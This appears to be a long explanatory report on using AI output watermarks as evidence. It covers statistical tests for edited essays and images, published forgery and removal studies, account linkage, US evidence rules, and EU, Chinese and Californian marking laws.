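A student whose essay carries Claude's mark may say that Claude only corrected the grammar. The mark alone can't show whether this is true, as Anthropic warns. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that a professor, hiring manager or court won't have read that warning before acting on a result. It also infers that if Claude only adds headings or converts a file, there may be no newly generated text to carry a mark.

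An earlier draft can help because it lets an analyst test the changed tokens separately. Suppose the final essay has 600 tokens, of which 150 differ from the draft, and the watermark uses a green list that covers half the vocabulary. If 80% of the changed tokens and 50% of the unchanged ones are green, the whole essay scores 3.7, just below the usual threshold of 4. The changed tokens alone score 7.3, while the unchanged ones score zero.

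This result would support the student's claim to have written the rest, provided the draft is older than the essay. A file history on the university's server would be better evidence of that than a date typed at the top of the page. However, 150 changed tokens would probably mean that Claude had done more than correct grammar.

### A marked fragment in a real photograph

Suppose someone claims that a photograph shows a flooded station. If a detection map shows the mark only in the floodwater, someone may have pasted an AI-generated flood into a real photograph of the station. If the mark covers only a poster on the wall, it has little bearing on the claim. An examiner should therefore describe what each marked region contains.

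A map shows where the mark is, which may not be where AI changed the picture. A post-hoc encoder works on the finished picture, so a tool that removes a litter bin might also mark everything around the edited area. Comparing the picture with the camera's original file would show which parts had changed.

An original would also have helped to settle the dispute over the politicians' images that Full Fact investigated.

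### A suspected forgery

Researchers at ETH Zurich showed that an attacker could learn enough from a text model's public interface to remove or forge its watermark. According to Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship*, the attack cost less than $50 and worked more than 80% of the time on average. In a separate experiment with existing unmarked text, a detector with an expected false positive rate of one in 1,000 classified at least 74% of the good paraphrases as watermarked. The researchers did not test Claude's watermark.

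*Reject and Report* tested three methods that look for signs of tampering in an image's starting noise, and none reliably detected forged watermarks. The forgeries were new images that reused a copied mark. One method flagged 20% to 24% of them, but also 97% to 98% of blurred genuine images. Another raised few false alarms but flagged at most 21% of the forgeries. The third flagged 19% to 40% of the forgeries and, with one of the watermarks, wrongly flagged 6% of untouched genuine images.

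Ordinary investigation may provide better evidence. If the examiner finds an older, higher-quality copy of the photograph without the mark, someone probably added the mark later. If the provider finds that the mark belongs to a stored picture of something else, it was probably copied from that picture.

### No mark found

To measure how much a negative result means for a disputed picture, an examiner can take 100 pictures known to carry the mark, apply the disputed picture's crop and compression to them, and run the detector on the results.

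If the detector finds 95 of the 100, a negative result is strong evidence that this system did not produce the picture, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. If it finds only 20, the ratio is 0.8, so a negative result is almost no evidence.

Even a strong negative result is evidence about only one system. Under the assumptions of the insurance example, finding no OpenAI mark would lower the probability that the flood was AI-generated from 5% to 3.8%. The examiner's report should therefore name the marks and versions tested, and should not conclude that the photograph is real.

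### Linking many items to one user

Short items that are too weak to test alone can provide strong evidence together. If *k* independent items have scores *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z<sub>k</sub>*, their pooled score is

$$Z=\frac{z_1+\dots+z_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Sixteen social-media posts that each score 1 have a pooled score of 4. The examiner has to choose the posts before seeing their scores and leave out reposts, because including them would count the same evidence more than once. The pooled score can't show that every post carries the mark, since a few strongly marked posts could produce it.

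If the provider gives each account its own key, pooling can also connect posts to an account. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested this with 12 watermarks that carry no payload, nine for text and three for images. The detector tried every simulated user's key and chose the one with the highest score, but returned no match if that score was below the key's threshold. With 16 users, it identified the correct user for at least 96% of outputs with every watermark.

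The threshold allowed an FPR of 1% for each key, which would be far too high for a large service. With a million accounts, a single text could match about 10,000 wrong keys by chance. Limiting the overall FPR to 0.1% would require a score of about 6, compared with 3.1 for one key. Reaching that score would take nearly four times as much text with the same strength of mark.

Even a correct match identifies an account, not necessarily a person. Several people may share the account, a thief may have used it, or it may belong to a company whose app serves thousands of customers.

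Aremu and colleagues also found that outsiders may not need the keys to identify an output's source. They trained a classifier on up to 4,000 outputs from each of 16 users, then tested it on new ones. It identified the correct user for 73% of texts with a green-list watermark and 91% of images with Tree-Ring, compared with about 6% for random guessing. It did little better than guessing when there was no watermark or when all users shared one key, so it must have relied on differences between the users' watermarks.

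These results come from favourable conditions. Few people publish thousands of outputs under a known name, and the Tree-Ring users' patterns differed in shape and size as well as in their random values. In a separate test, a classifier identified all 100 of one user's texts but also wrongly assigned 48 of 1,500 other texts to that user. If one text in 1,000 came from the user, about 97% of the classifier's matches would be wrong.

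Watermarking still poses a privacy risk because a watermark travels with the content, while an account log stays with the provider. Aremu and colleagues describe an authority that gets the keys for one investigation, keeps them, and could then recognise everything the same accounts publish later, including anonymous posts on other services. A provider can reduce this risk by sharing keys among many accounts, changing them regularly and limiting access to the detector, but each of these measures makes legitimate tracing harder. Aremu and colleagues want providers to report how accurately their watermarks can identify users and how well the watermarks survive editing.

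### Traces of marked text in another model

Pooling can also help show that a developer trained a model on another company's watermarked text. The new model may learn a slight preference for the tokens the watermark favoured, an effect researchers call radioactivity. A single answer would not reveal this preference, but a large collection of answers might.

Suppose a green list covers half the vocabulary and the suspect model chooses green tokens 51% of the time. The expected score over *T* tokens is then 0.02√*T*, so an examiner would need about 40,000 tokens to reach a score of 4. As in any green-list test, the examiner should count each repeated combination of tokens only once. The prompts must also contain no watermarked text, because the model could copy the watermark from them.

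When the preference is this small, the words that a model normally favours could be green more often than not by chance. The examiner can check this by scoring the same output with thousands of random keys. A score that stands out only with the provider's real key is much better evidence. Scoring output from a similar model that did not train on the text would be another useful control.

A trace would not show that the developer deliberately copied a competitor, because watermarked answers are widespread on the web and a crawler could have collected them by accident. The size of the trace might help distinguish a few stray pages from a large set of copied answers, but that size also depends on the training method.

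### How US courts treat such findings

No US court seems to have published a ruling yet on whether a watermark result is admissible. In federal courts, an expert who relies on a detector must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the expert to use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The rule doesn't clearly apply if an employee of the insurer simply uploads the picture to a portal and prints the result. A certificate can authenticate the printout under Rule 902(13), but it doesn't show that the result is reliable.

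A proposed Rule 707, as revised by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), would close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests with a low error rate. The other side would also get advance notice.

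The draft defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. SynthID's neural detector would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a program that counts green tokens would.

Under the draft's explanatory note, a court would consider whether developers had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent bodies had evaluated it, and whether the opposing party had access to it. Current watermark detectors would have difficulty meeting these criteria. Google did its own testing of SynthID-O, which differs from the version in its products. If the provider keeps its detector secret, the kiosk owner's lawyer can't check the result.

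Commenters disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. A watermark with a calculable false positive rate is a good candidate for an exception, because another statistician can check the calculation. But the calculation accounts only for chance errors, and a court would still need someone to explain forgery, ordinary AI editing and the number of tests run.

Rule 707 is unlikely to settle these questions soon. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the original version, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026, after the public comments, it decided to study the rule further rather than open a new round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

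The committee is also drafting Rule 901(c), for evidence that one side says was fabricated with AI. At present, the kiosk owner needs only enough evidence for a reasonable finding that the picture is what the owner says it is. Under the draft, the insurer would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that the picture was fabricated. The owner would then have to show that the picture is more likely than not authentic, and a witness who remembers the flood would not ordinarily be enough.

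A watermark supported by a matching log entry would probably meet the insurer's initial burden. A watermark alone is less likely to, because a lightly edited photograph could also carry one. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes eight facts that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed as possible support for a challenge. They include missing metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held the evidence, but not a watermark result.

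At the committee's meeting in October 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said that each company runs its own watermarking system and that these systems will improve but will not become completely reliable. The committee has seen few disputes so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

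The survey can't include fabrications that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. Nobody has established that AI made them, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed them. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* nevertheless reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" work on AI rules.

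## What robustness and detection do laws and codes demand?

US courts have yet to decide how reliable a watermark result must be before they accept it as evidence. In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the costs and the state of the art.

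The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, so the duty now covers old and new systems. Providers don't have to mark content generated before August 2.

A provider is a company or other body, based anywhere, that develops an AI system or has one developed and offers it in the EU under its own name. OpenAI therefore must mark the ChatGPT picture of the flooded station. The social network where the picture appears has no duty under the AI Act to look for the mark or preserve it. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the EU's AI Office supervises companies whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, according to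 the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

### What the four words mean

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define the four qualities. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

A solution is effective if people can use it to distinguish the provider's AI content from other content. It is reliable if it identifies that content accurately under normal conditions, across everything the system generates. It is robust if it stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks, and interoperable if detection works across different providers' systems. A provider that marks its output but offers no means of detection doesn't comply.

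"Technically feasible" is an objective test, so a small company can't argue that a standard technique is beyond its own engineers. But providers don't have to use techniques that are experimental or not yet available, and the cost of implementation also counts. Providers must update their marks and detectors as accepted practice improves.

### What providers need not mark

The law exempts standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the user's material, and systems legally authorised for fighting crime from marking. The Commission's examples of exempt changes include grammar correction, noise reduction and translation. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Removing a litter bin from a photograph of a station would probably be exempt, but adding floodwater would not.

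Anthropic marks more than the Commission requires, because its watermark works at the level of the model. For example, it marks Claude's translations.

The Commission also treats source code, single words, image captions and messages between machines as outside the rule. Some technical output that stays within a company needs no mark either. A car's navigation system may rely on metadata alone if its output can't leave the product.

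### What signatories of the Code accept

The law doesn't prescribe a technique. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. The code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

| Subject | The law, as the Commission reads it | What signatories accept |
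|---|---|---|
| Marking | Any technique or combination that meets the four qualities | Signed metadata plus an invisible watermark; a watermark alone for plain text |
| Detection | Available to people who may see the content | A free detector, with an exception for text |
| Robustness | Accuracy after common changes and attacks, where feasible | The same aim, with a list of changes |
| Testing | The provider must be able to show that it complies | Tests before release and regularly afterwards |
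| Interoperability | Detection across providers, where feasible | A working arrangement by February 2, 2027 |

Signatories use two layers, metadata and a watermark, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements for most content. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it has only the watermark. Fingerprinting is optional and isn't sufficient on its own.

Marks should survive compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, changes of speed and pitch, word substitution, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. They should also survive printing and scanning, or the filming of a screen. Signatories must also test marks against deliberate copying, removal and regeneration, but they choose which attacks are plausible for their product.

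The general public must be able to use the detector if they may see the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups can check content for free without a volume limit. For plain text, signatories may restrict the detector to verified experts from such groups until the technology improves.

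Signatories also make two smaller promises that matter for examiners. They let users download a signed result containing a hash of the tested file, the time and an identifier for the detector, and they retire a detector only if its replacement still finds older marks. The second promise protects old evidence, but it seems to prevent a provider from simply abandoning a watermark that forgers have learned to copy.

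The interoperability promise could make uploads easier to check. One option is a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, so that a platform needn't run them all. However, attackers could read the signpost too, and if they removed it, the platform would have to run every detector.

Signing the Code creates no presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament and Council. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories have kept their commitments, and may reduce fines for those that have. Providers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

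### Who has signed, and what they mark

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 95 signatories to the Code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list, but the law applies equally to them if they offer generative systems in the EU.

For images, OpenAI's combination of SynthID and signed metadata matches the two layers in the Code. Practice differs more for text. In August, Anthropic was the only one of the three largest developers marking text for the European rules, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). Anthropic marked text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. Google had used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 but had not introduced text marking for these rules.

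OpenAI followed in October with a watermark for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU, as *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reported. The watermark also covers code, according to *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026), although the Commission excludes source code from the duty.

Access to detectors doesn't always match the Code. Anthropic accepts applications from nearly the same groups as the Code lists, but OpenAI's narrower rules for its text detector appear to exclude most newsrooms and police forces. Google has promised fact-checkers unlimited access, but to provide it, Google would need to give them a way around its portal's limits.

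### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. Providers must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public, and a hidden label to the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Chinese rules also bind the platforms that distribute content. A platform must check the metadata of uploads and tell users whether an item is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. This compulsory detection relies mainly on metadata, which a screenshot removes.

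An October 2025 amendment delayed the start of California's AI Transparency Act from January 2026 to August 2, 2026. The act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must offer a free public detector and embed a hidden disclosure that names the provider and the system. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible.

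The same amendment extends the rules to large platforms from January 1, 2027. They will have to look for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and avoid knowingly stripping it.

### No numerical pass mark

None of these rules sets a maximum false positive rate, a minimum true positive rate, or a standard crop or compression test for a watermark. The numbers in China's technical standard concern visible labels. For example, the height of the lettering on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side.

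Signatories of the European Code must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied content and report how accuracy changes with the content's length and size. Until regulators endorse common benchmarks, companies use their own. The Code's glossary describes the error rate as the chance that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. Read literally, this counts false positives but not missed marks, so a detector that never reported a mark would have an error rate of zero.

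The choice of test can determine the result. A mark that easily survives a crop to 90% of the area may be undetectable after a crop to 10%, yet both tests count as cropping. The Code requires test conditions that represent real use, and authorities can ask for the documentation and access to the detector, but two companies could still publish results that nobody can compare.

Current techniques also cannot withstand some of the listed changes, such as translation, so for now the duty amounts to using the best established one and testing it honestly.

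### Short text and open-weight models

The Code exempts "very short text" but requires a watermark on plain text of more than 200 tokens. At about that length, the detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested missed most marked passages. The Code acknowledges the lower reliability and therefore lets providers restrict the detector to experts. This may prevent some misunderstandings, but it won't help experts find marks that the detector misses.

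Open-source AI systems have to comply with Article 50(2), but a model released on its own does not count as a system. A company that publishes only the weights of an image generator therefore does not have to mark the generator's output, but a company that builds an app on those weights does. The European Commission encourages developers to build the mark into the model, for example as a signature in the image decoder, though users could replace that decoder.

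The Code is also more lenient toward open-source releases. Other signatories must prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but open-source developers need only mention good practice in their documentation. From 2027, California will go further by barring websites that offer models for download from knowingly hosting a generative system that fails to add the required disclosures. This won't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

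### Too weak or too early?

The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) objected that a draft of the Code made the record of a file's history optional. It proposed requiring information about the tools used and the order of edits, while protecting information about people by default. The final Code kept the full history optional.

The objection is strong, because a record of edits could show what AI had changed, which a bare mark can't. But the record would be in the metadata, which the AI Act doesn't oblige platforms to keep. A mandatory record would therefore help much more if platforms also had to preserve it.

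Other critics think the duty came too soon, at least for text. The software engineer Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that text has far less room than an image for a hidden signal. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, adds that the law addresses a threat that never really materialised and mostly burdens people who use AI properly. If an honest user asks Claude to translate a letter, the translation is marked, but someone who wants to deceive can have a second model rewrite the text to remove the mark. Part of the burden comes from Anthropic's decision to mark more than the law requires.

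Scott Aaronson, whose proposal led to today's text watermarks, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still lacks effective detection tools. Byrne (2026) reported his reaction in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* on the day the transition ended.

Both criticisms have merit, but for different kinds of content. The best image watermarks survive ordinary edits well enough that regulators could set a common cropping and compression test with a fixed false positive rate. A similar standard for 200-token texts would be either too strict for most current systems to meet or too lenient to support an accusation against a student.
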